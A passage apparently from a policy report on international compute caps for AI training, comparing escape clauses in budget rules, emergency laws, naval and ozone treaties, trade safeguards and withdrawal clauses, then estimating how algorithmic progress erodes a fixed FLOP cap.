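Progress has been much slower. The central bank paid out nothing in 2023 or 2024. According to the Federal Finance Administration, the shortfall fell by only 0.4 billion francs in 2024, to 26.8 billion. The ordinary budget produced a structural surplus of 1.3 billion, but new extraordinary items, mainly support for refugees from Ukraine, used up 0.9 billion of it. The government would need to repay about 2.4 billion a year to eliminate the shortfall by 2035.

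The burden of using the clause therefore fell once it became painful, but Parliament kept the duty to repay in full. From 2027, the cost of supporting Ukrainian refugees moves into the ordinary budget. The Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* (2026) projects no extraordinary spending needs for that year, for the first time in seven years.

The Swiss government wants to spend 24 billion francs on arms. In August 2026 the Free Democrats (FDP), the party that Watson's *Hauptsache keine Steuern* calls the mother of the debt brake, proposed treating 4 billion for air defence as extraordinary spending. They argued that the rapid development of drones had been a shock. The Federal Finance Administration considered this unlawful because the government can plan its military spending and lasting military capabilities are not a temporary need. By September, Bilanz's *Streit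 um Schuldenbremse* (2026) was reporting a proposal to declare the whole 24 billion extraordinary.

Parliament has since turned to a special fund. In December the Council of States voted to let the fund start before voters decide on the tax increase meant to finance it. Moneycab's *Ständerat will Rüstungsfonds bei Nein zu Mehrwertsteuer kürzen* quotes one member's objection that borrowing before the revenue is certain would indirectly undo the debt brake. The bill has gone back to the National Council.

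### The European Union's escape clauses

The EU limits its members' deficits and debts, and since 2011 its rules have included a general escape clause for a severe downturn in the euro area or the whole Union. In March 2020 finance ministers agreed to use it for the first time. The clause let governments depart from their normal budget plans, as long as this did not endanger their finances in the medium term.

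The EU economy had returned to its pre-pandemic size by the end of 2021. The Commission had intended to end the pandemic exception after 2022, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rise in energy prices led it to keep the clause active through 2023.

A 2024 reform tightened the procedure. Ministers now activate the general clause for one year at a time. They can also activate a national clause for a fixed period when a single country faces exceptional circumstances outside its control.

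Since 2025 governments have used the national clause to rearm. It allows a country to spend up to an extra 1.5 per cent of national output on defence over four years without disciplinary proceedings. Germany was the first to ask, in April 2025. When Italy received permission in 2026, 18 other member states were already using the clause, according to cash's *Wegen Energiekrise* (2026). The national clause is now almost general in practice, since it covers 19 of the 27 members.

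Countries may now also use part of the defence allowance for investments that reduce their dependence on imported fossil fuels, such as solar panels. They may spend up to 0.3 per cent of national output this way in any year from 2026 to 2028, and no more than 0.6 per cent over the three years. The overall allowance stays at 1.5 per cent, so the change diverts spending from defence to energy without raising the total. But it shows how a government can add a second purpose to an existing exception, which is easier than arguing for a new one.

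### Emergency money outside the American caps

Under the American budget caps of 1990 and 2011, the limit rose automatically by any amount that Congress and the president both designated as emergency spending. Congress did not have to cut anything else, then or later.

Some of these designations were hard to justify. In the autumn of 1998 Congress designated about $21 billion as emergency spending in one budget law, including money for peacekeeping in Bosnia, where American troops had been since 1995, and for computer repairs ahead of the year 2000. A year later it designated about $4.5 billion for the 2000 census, although the Constitution requires a census every ten years.

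The Budget Control Act of 2011 defined an emergency as something sudden, urgent, unforeseen and temporary. No court enforces the definition. If a senator objects to an emergency designation, keeping it takes 60 votes, which are easy to get when both parties want the money.

War funding had its own exemption from the spending cap. For 2020, the Trump administration tried to use this exemption for ordinary defence costs by asking Congress to label about $98 billion of the Pentagon's regular budget as war spending, but Congress raised the cap instead.

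The largest sums went to events that most people would call emergencies. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law of March 2020, included $326 billion of emergency spending from the capped part of the budget. In April 2024, under a later set of caps, Congress designated $95 billion as emergency spending, mainly for Ukraine, Israel and allies in Asia. The war in Ukraine was urgent, but it was no longer unforeseen, since it had begun more than two years earlier.

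Requiring both Congress and the president to agree to an emergency designation restrains spending somewhat. In March 2025 President Trump declined to approve about $2.9 billion of the emergency funding in a budget law, and leading senators of both parties protested that he had to accept all of it or none. But the requirement restrains spending only when Congress and the president disagree, and in most of these cases they had negotiated the designation together as part of a larger deal.

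### Ending an emergency under the National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a Senate committee found that the United States was still formally in four states of emergency, the oldest dating from the banking crisis of 1933. Together they gave the president access to some 470 special legal provisions. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which lets the president declare an emergency alone but requires him to name the statutory powers he intends to use. An emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Both houses must consider every six months whether to end it, but for four decades they did not do so.

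Congress also allowed simple majorities in both houses to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not require the president's signature. The Supreme Court effectively removed this power in INS v. Chadha (1983), a case about deportation.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House of Representatives could not constitutionally use a statutory power to overrule the immigration authorities' decision to suspend Jagdish Rai Chadha's deportation. An action of Congress that changes people's legal rights is legislation, so it must pass both houses and go to the president, who may veto it. A concurrent resolution to end an emergency does not meet this requirement because it passes both houses but never goes to the president.

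In 1985 Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president who wants to keep an emergency in force now needs the support of only 34 of 100 senators or 146 of 435 representatives to prevent an override.

In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to spend more on a border wall than Congress had approved. He had asked for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, and after a 35-day government shutdown Congress gave him $1.375 billion for barriers. He declared the emergency on 15 February, partly to redirect $3.6 billion from military construction projects. Both houses voted twice to end the emergency.

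| 2019 | House | Senate | Attempt to override the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resolution | 245–182 | 59–41 | House, 248–181 (needed 286) |
| Second resolution | 236–174 | 54–41 | Senate, 53–36 (needed 60) |

President Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump declared a new one when he returned in January 2025. Congress has ended only one emergency under the Act, the one for COVID-19 in April 2023, and Biden signed that resolution a month before he planned to end the emergency anyway.

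House leaders have also found a way to avoid such votes. The Act sets deadlines in calendar days that are meant to force a vote on any resolution to end an emergency. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada.

About 50 emergencies were in force by 2025. Most support sanctions against foreign governments or individuals. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979, and every president since then has renewed it each year. These renewals show that annual renewal by the president is a weak test, although the number of emergencies does not by itself prove abuse, since some of the sanctions have wide support in Congress.

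In February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, does not include the power to impose tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the act. The Court did not decide whether a trade deficit can be an emergency, and the declarations stayed in force.

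The German court had taken a similar approach in 2023. Judges in both countries let politicians decide whether an emergency existed, but examined what the government did with its emergency powers. A compute law that relies on courts should therefore state exactly what an emergency permits, because judges are more likely to enforce those limits than a definition of "emergency".

Trump responded by using the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15 per cent for 150 days to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems. Only Congress can extend that period, so a president who wants to continue such tariffs needs majorities in both houses. Under the National Emergencies Act, by contrast, his opponents need two thirds of both houses to stop him.

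### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposed that extending a state of emergency should require more votes the longer it lasts. Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, wrote about the detention of terrorism suspects following the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thought governments would need special powers after an attack but would try to keep them too long.

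| Stage | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature is not sitting | none beyond the executive |
| Next two or three months | simple majority |
| Next two months | 60 per cent |
| Next two months | 70 per cent |
| Each further two months | 80 per cent |

From about the seventh month, 21 of 100 senators could end the emergency. After it ended, the majority needed to declare a new one would fall back in two-month steps, so a government could not simply let an emergency lapse and declare another the next day.

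Ackerman expected the rule to change behaviour from the start. A president who knows he will need opposition votes in a few months has reason to use his powers cautiously. Legislators who fear looking weak can vote for the emergency at first and oppose a later extension. Ackerman drew partly on the Roman Republic, where a consul could appoint someone else as dictator in a crisis, for no more than six months. About 90 dictators served over three centuries, and none broke the time limit.

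He had little faith in definitions of an emergency unless the executive has to share the decision, because a president can always find lawyers to stretch the wording. The designation of census money as emergency spending supports his distrust of definitions, although in that case Congress and the president shared the decision and stretched the definition together.

South Africa has a simpler version of the rule. Under section 37 of its constitution, the National Assembly can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and extend it once, for up to three months, by a simple majority. Each later extension needs the votes of 60 per cent of all members. Ackerman called this a breakthrough but saw that a dominant party could defeat it. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, 26 more than the 60 per cent threshold. After the 2024 election it had 159, so it would now need votes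 from other parties.

The government can also avoid the 60 per cent rule by using another law. During the pandemic it declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it by a month at a time without a vote in parliament, and it lasted two years. Unlike a state of emergency, it did not let the government suspend constitutional rights, but it did support a strict lockdown.

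Critics object that a small minority could end emergency powers while the danger is still real. Ackerman makes a related complaint about Poland's constitution, which allows only one 60-day extension whatever the circumstances. He warns that a gap between the law and reality encourages officials to break the law. His own rule allows further extensions, but a divided legislature may be unable to reach 80 per cent. Germany's 2025 amendment, which came from a deal among its three largest centrist parties, won 71 per cent of the votes cast.

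The rule could also encourage secrecy, since a government that needs opposition votes has more reason to hide its mistakes. To counter this, Ackerman proposes giving opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with full access to documents.

Other lawyers rejected the idea more fundamentally, including Tribe and Gudridge in their reply, *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*. David Cole, a civil liberties lawyer, objected that Ackerman's proposal would let the government detain people without evidence against them, and that a large vote could not justify this. He also thought judges protect unpopular minorities better than legislators do. Cole's objection matters less for a compute cap, where an emergency declaration would relax a restriction on companies rather than let the government detain anyone.

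Ackerman accepted that a constitutional amendment had no chance in the United States and suggested an ordinary statute. But a later Congress could grant the same emergency powers again by a simple majority, whatever the earlier statute required. A more modest reform would make emergencies end unless Congress approves them. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019, would have ended an emergency after 30 days unless both houses voted to approve it. That would avoid the problem *Chadha* created, since a president cannot veto Congress's failure to act.

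Rising majorities suit powers that a government uses continuously, such as detention or a tariff, because the legislature can stop them at any point. A training run may finish before the required majority has risen far. A data centre working at a steady 10^19 FLOP/s completes 10^25 operations in under 12 days and 10^26 in under four months. Under Ackerman's timetable, the smaller run could finish while the emergency still needed only a simple majority, and the larger one before it needed more than 60 per cent. An exemption from a compute cap would therefore need its largest majority at the start.

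## Escape clauses in treaties that cap quantities

Governments have also used treaties to limit warships, nuclear weapons, tariffs and the production of harmful chemicals. No parliament or court has authority over the parties, so these treaties usually set out when a state may exceed the limit and how it may leave. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are the closest match for a compute cap. They limited ships when designers could make each generation larger than the last and every navy watched what its rivals were building.

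### The Washington Treaty of 1922

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Treaty on 6 February 1922. The treaty forbids them to build any capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) above 35,000 tons. It also caps the total tonnage of each fleet's capital ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

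The treaty could be loosened or ended under three articles.

- Article XXI let a party call a conference if it thought that changed circumstances had affected its naval security, but any amendment needed everyone's agreement. The United States also had to arrange a conference after eight years to consider technical developments.
- Article XXII let a party at war suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended. If the others could not agree on a response, each of them could do the same.
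- Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until the end of 1936, and after that until two years after any party gave notice. The party did not have to give a reason, and its notice ended the treaty for all five.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the Washington Naval Treaty in 1936. The letter, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), cites Article XXIII and gives no reason. In a separate note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Japan's ambassador explained that his government wanted to abolish the ratio system, which limited its battle fleet to three fifths the size of the American one. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed.

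### The escalator clause of 1930

The Washington Treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each but set no total for them, so navies competed by building more. In April 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. France and Italy stayed outside this part of the treaty. Article 21, later known as the escalator clause, protected the three parties against naval construction by countries outside it.

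A party could use Article 21 if it judged that an outsider's new ships had materially affected its security. It had to tell the other parties how much extra tonnage it needed and why, but it did not need their consent. The other parties could then make a proportionate increase in the same category of ship.

In 1936 Britain used the clause to exceed its 150,000-ton destroyer limit by keeping 40,000 tons of old destroyers it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States had the same limit, so it could also keep an extra 40,000 tons. Japan's limit was 105,500 tons, so its proportionate share was about 28,000. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reported that the United States followed "very reluctantly" and that Japan planned to keep extra submarines as well as destroyers, although Britain had named only destroyers. American officials had already disagreed about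 how to read the clause, for example over whether a rival's additional light cruisers would entitle the United States to heavy ones.

One party's exception thus extended to all three within months, as the drafters had intended. Each increase was of a fixed size, and the other totals stayed in place. The clause deserves only modest credit for this, because Japan had already ended the Washington Treaty and the 1930 totals were due to expire that December.

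### How the battleship limit rose to 45,000 tons

Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* without it on 25 March. The treaty dropped limits on total tonnage and limited only the size and armament of each ship. The limit for battleships remained 35,000 tons. Their guns could not exceed 14 inches, but this limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington Treaty failed to accept it by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the gun limit rose without a new negotiation.

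Article 25 dealt with larger ships. If an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, a party could depart from them in the following way:

1. It notified the others, stating exactly what it planned to do and why.
2. All the parties consulted, with the aim of keeping any departures as small as possible.
3. Three months after the notice, every party could depart from the limits, unless they had agreed otherwise.

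In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say, and they had no proof that it was. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* records a meeting in London at which the French representative said his government could not be certain, and warned about the consequences of a first departure. Cordell Hull, the US Secretary of State, admitted in a telegram of 8 March, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He would have preferred to rely on Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstance, but its text allowed departures only from a party's annual building programme.

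Hull conceded the choice of article in a later telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*. He proposed announcing that Japan's silence left the three governments with "no alternative" but to accept reports that it was building such ships. The reports were correct, as Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons, in November 1937. Yet according to *Navy Strength*, a press report from April 1938, Japanese naval circles regretted the American decision and warned that it would force Japan to build bigger ships.

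Parties to a compute treaty could easily face the same problem if they suspected an outsider of a secret training run. Drafters could let a refusal to answer questions trigger the escape clause by itself, so governments would at least not have to claim more evidence than they have. But a state may also refuse because it resents the request or wants to protect other secrets.

Hull wanted no upper limit. After three months of talks, the three governments signed a protocol on 30 June 1938 that set a new limit of 45,000 tons. Hansard (1938) records the First Lord of the Admiralty telling the Commons that this was more than Britain had wanted but "the lowest figure on which agreement could be reached". Britain announced that it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. *Naval Policy* (Timaru Herald, 1938) reports that Germany signed a similar protocol the same day and the Soviet Union did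 so in July. Italy joined in December. The duty to consult had therefore led to a new limit instead of an open-ended departure, and most of the European naval powers were still bound by it. The limit lasted 14 months, until war began in September 1939 and Britain used the war clause to suspend its obligations.

### Rearmament and the naval collapse

Japan's rearmament explains much more of the collapse than the wording of the clauses does. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931, announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations, and was demanding a parity that the United States and Britain would not grant. Observers had expected its 1934 notice for so long that, according to The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934), it did not materially change the international situation. If Japan had been unable to end the treaty lawfully, it would probably have broken it.

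The clauses did affect the timing of construction. Japanese designers began work on the *Yamato* in 1934, but the navy laid the keel only after the Washington Treaty had expired. But Italy started building battleships of about 40,000 tons in 1934, while still a party to the treaty, without using an escape clause.

Article XXIII itself did some damage, because Japan's notice also released four countries that had not asked to leave. They had to negotiate a replacement from scratch, and it did not limit total tonnage. But a clause that released only Japan might not have held the others for long, because the United States probably would not have kept to 525,000 tons while Japan built freely. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation*, blames the system's scope and argues that its breakdown showed how vulnerable arms limits are when they leave out some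 countries and some kinds of weapon.

### Adjustments and amendments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. It caps what each country produces and what it consumes, and it calculates consumption in a way that governments can check from company and customs records:

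consumption = production + imports − exports

The parties can change the limits by two procedures.

| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | amounts and dates for chemicals already under control | any part of the treaty, including the list of chemicals |
| Vote if consensus fails | two thirds of those voting, with a majority of developing and of developed countries | two thirds of those voting |
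| Ratification | none | required |
| Whom it binds | every party, six months after formal notification | only states that ratify it |

The original Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In 1990 the parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. No parliament had to ratify either change. Adding a new group of chemicals takes much longer because countries must ratify an amendment. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, the parties agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The United States ratified the amendment in 2022.

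A country that opposes an adjustment cannot opt out of it. It can only leave the whole protocol, which takes a year's notice and is possible only after four years under its limits. No country has left. The parties have always agreed on adjustments by consensus, without a vote. The voting rule may still help produce that consensus, since a government that expects to lose a vote has less reason to hold out.

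Adjustments can loosen a limit as well as tighten it, but the parties have mostly used them to bring dates forward. This was partly luck, because chemical companies developed substitutes faster than expected. Richer countries also paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch. If the substitutes had failed, the parties might have used the same procedure to push dates back.

### Essential and critical uses

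Once a chemical's limit falls to zero, a country may ask the other parties for an exemption. For most chemicals, it must show that the use is essential, meaning it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and that no feasible alternative exists. An expert panel reviews the request, and the parties decide how much to allow. The main example was CFC inhalers for asthma, which received exemptions until the mid-2010s while manufacturers reformulated the drugs and got the new versions approved.

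The test for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil, is looser. A use is critical if going without the gas would cause significant market disruption and no technically and economically feasible alternative is available. The applicant must also be trying to find an alternative. Developed countries had to stop using the gas in 2005, except for exempted uses. The United States asked for by far the most exemptions, largely for strawberries and tomatoes.

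| Year | US critical uses authorised (tonnes, approximate) | Share of 1991 consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,550 | 37% |
| 2008 | 5,360 | 21% |
| 2010 | 3,230 | 13% |
| 2012 | 1,020 | 4% |
| 2014 | 440 | 1.7% |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% |

In the year before the phase-out, the ordinary limit on methyl bromide was 30 per cent of 1991 consumption. The exemptions for 2005 authorised more than that. Other governments objected, and the parties had to hold a special meeting in March 2004 to settle the dispute. They required the United States to take part of the amount from existing stocks and limited new production and imports to 30 per cent. After that the authorised amounts fell every year, and the United States sought no exemption for 2017.

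The protocol treats another use of the same gas differently. Countries may fumigate traded goods to keep out pests (quarantine and pre-shipment use) without limit and without asking the other parties. They have used roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for this since the 1990s, with no lasting decline. Critical uses shrank, probably in part because countries had to justify each tonne afresh. But many importing countries require fumigation, and substitutes for it are harder to find, so the difference in rules explains only part of the difference in results.

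### Trade safeguards

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise to keep their tariffs on most goods below agreed ceilings. A safeguard lets a government exceed a ceiling, or restrict imports in another way, when a surge of imports threatens a domestic industry. The agreement on safeguards that came into force in 1995 attaches these conditions:

- A national authority must hold a public investigation and find that increased imports are causing or threatening "serious injury". It may not blame imports for harm that has other causes, such as falling demand.
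- The measure may last four years, or eight if a new investigation supports an extension, and the government must relax it gradually. It must then wait before protecting the same product again, normally for as long as the measure lasted.
- The government must try to agree on compensation with the exporting countries, usually lower tariffs on other goods. If the talks fail, exporters may retaliate by withdrawing equivalent concessions. They must wait three years if imports really did rise in absolute terms and the measure follows the rules.

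The three-year wait makes an honest safeguard cheaper than it was under the earlier rules, when governments generally preferred anti-dumping duties.

In March 2002, for example, President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel imports, meant to last three years. The EU, Japan and other exporters challenged them at the WTO, whose appeal judges confirmed in November 2003 that the United States had not met the conditions for using the escape clause. The EU was ready to put tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December, more than a year early, saying that they had achieved their purpose.

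In 2018 President Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on steel, citing national security. The trade rules have a security exception, separate from their escape clause, with no injury test, time limit or compensation. A WTO panel ruled against the United States in 2022, but the US government rejected the ruling, saying that a panel could not judge its security. A carefully limited escape clause does much less to restrain a government that can choose a vaguer one in the same treaty. A compute treaty with a strict procedure for emergency training runs and a broad exception for national security would have this weakness.

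### Leaving because of "extraordinary events"

Arms control treaties made since the 1960s commonly let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party has to describe these events, but nobody else has to accept the description. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys several of these clauses and notes that governments have disputed whether some withdrawals were legitimate.

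The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. From 1974 each could keep up to 100 interceptors at a single site. President Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, arguing that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. By 2017 the United States had deployed only 44 long-range interceptors, so the cap on numbers had not been the main obstacle. The treaty had prohibited such a deployment because the interceptors were at two sites and defended the whole country.

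Russia responded to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty by abandoning START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never come into force. But three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended, the two countries had signed a new agreement to reduce warheads, so the withdrawal did not end all limits on nuclear weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty caps most of its members at zero nuclear weapons and requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended it a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the original notice remained. Many governments rejected this argument, and the parties have never settled whether North Korea is still a member. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The notice period gave other countries time to negotiate in 1993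 but almost none in 2003. A withdrawal clause could prevent such short notice by requiring a party that suspends or cancels its notice to give full notice again before leaving.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, ended without either country withdrawing. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It took effect in February 2011 for an initial ten years and permitted one extension of up to five years, which the two presidents agreed on days before the treaty would have lapsed. In February 2023 Russia accused the United States of violations and suspended its participation, though the treaty had no suspension clause. Russia said it would still observe the limits, but it stopped exchanging data and allowing inspections, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits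 for another year if the United States did too. They reached no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

### Notice periods

| Treaty | Notice required | Must the party cite extraordinary events? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Treaty | two years, ending no earlier than December 1936 | no |
| Montreal Protocol | one year, after four years under its limits | no |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | one year, after three years in force | no |
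| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | one year, longer for a party at war | yes |
| ABM Treaty | six months | yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | three months | yes |
| New START | three months | yes |

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied withdrawal clauses in treaties on many subjects. By Finke's reading of their data on 86 agreements, a four-month notice period falls at the 28th percentile, so the three months in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and New START is short compared with treaties in general. A government that feels threatened won't promise to wait two years before responding, even though a sudden exit is most dangerous when a treaty covers weapons.

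*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out two theoretical advantages of long notice periods. States join more readily if they know they can leave, and they worry less about another state leaving suddenly. A long notice period may also outlast the government that gave notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the rules delayed its exit until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. The United States rejoined under his successor 107 days later. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the agreement's initial three-year bar on giving notice no longer applied, and the United States was out a year later, with most of his term left.

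Finke recommends a four-month withdrawal clause for a compute treaty only because outsiders might catch up. Without such outsiders he would include no withdrawal clause, and he cites the relative success of the Washington Treaty. However, that treaty let any party end it without giving a reason. Its advantage was that no party could do so before the end of 1936, so it is better evidence for a long fixed term than for a treaty with no exit.

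### Exceptions that spread

The clauses that kept limits in force let a state exceed them by a stated amount or for a stated time while remaining a party. Critical-use exemptions and trade safeguards both did this, and the 1938 consultations did it briefly. Withdrawal and expiry ended the Washington Treaty, the ABM Treaty and New START. Governments use withdrawal clauses when they have already decided that a limit no longer suits them, so these cases do not show that the clauses destroy treaties. Japan wanted a larger fleet and the United States wanted missile defences before either gave notice.

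Exceptions are also much easier to contain if one country's use of them doesn't threaten another. American farmers' exemption for methyl bromide gave French farmers no new reason to use more, but the United States and Japan felt obliged to match Britain when it kept 40,000 tons of destroyers. An exemption to train a large model for vaccine research might stay contained, provided that other governments could verify the purpose. If they believed the model had military uses, they would probably demand exemptions of the same size.

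## Why a fixed compute number weakens without being amended

A compute cap can also weaken without any exemption, amendment or withdrawal, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. If so, a cap set between those two amounts of compute would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable GPT-5.

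### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. At a factor of 3, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train this year takes 3 × 10^24 next year and 10^24 the year after. Most estimates include gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

The usual historical estimate is that the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold each year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Their method assumes that all laboratories have equally good techniques at any given time. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, calls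 this assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and accepts that it could have badly distorted the result.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a factor of about 6. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and then fitted this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

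Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average across three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within each family share a training recipe but differ in size. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore match last year's capability with about one-sixth of the compute, since the natural logarithm of compute can fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77.

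k is the weak point because it depends on only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. Across the three families, the plausible range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest estimates concern catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty. It tracks the smallest amount of compute that had produced each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell by a median factor of 16 a year across the scores, and by a factor of about 60 in a weighted average. At those rates, the compute needed halves every 2.9 months and every 2 months, respectively.

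The rates for individual scores range from about 2 to 30,000 a year, and some rely on only two record-setting models, so neither headline figure is precise. MIRI's guess is 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Two models from the same Chinese company show how fast catch-up can be. Qwen2.5-72B took roughly 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, scored higher with a tenth as much training compute. The draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would have forbidden the first model and allowed the second, subject to monitoring.

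A recent experiment suggests much slower progress, at least for small models. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using the best-known public recipe and dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. The compute needed to reach the same performance fell by a factor of 1.57 a year, and better data contributed more than better model designs. But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of a 10^25 cap, and they expect some improvements to help only much larger models.

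Ho's current best guess is a factor of 10 a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. He adds that his guess might change from one day to the next. Since nobody has a reliable figure, a drafter should at least check how a cap would perform at several rates.

### The drift formula

Suppose the cap is C and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year. After t years, the cap allows what would have taken this much compute at the start:

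C × a^t

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after five years developers under a cap of 10^25 FLOP can do what would originally have required 10^25 × 3^5, or about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP. If it becomes six times as efficient each year, the figure is 7.8 × 10^28 FLOP. Both are above 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the four caps that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

To keep the allowed capability constant, the legislature would have to lower the cap to C ÷ a^t. That means halving it every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln a months.

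| Yearly factor (a) | What a 10^25 cap allows after five years, in starting-year FLOP | Months between halvings | Cap needed in year five (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 18.4 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 7.6 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| 6 | 7.8 × 10^28 | 4.6 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^30 | 3.6 | 1.0 × 10^20 |

Lowering the cap this far would create new problems. At a factor of 3, the cap in year five would be about an eighth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete a run of that size in under three months at 40 per cent of their top speed. The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let people keep up to 16 such chips outside monitored sites. By then the cap would also restrict universities and small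 companies, which a high limit is supposed to leave alone.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses one rate, *a*, for every year and every size of model, but there is little reason to expect the rate to be constant across either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that improving algorithms is intellectual work, which AI systems may take over relatively early. If they do, *a* could rise sharply. It could also fall if researchers run out of good ideas.

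There is better evidence that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed algorithmic improvements from a small modern model to measure how much compute each one saved. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, while the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

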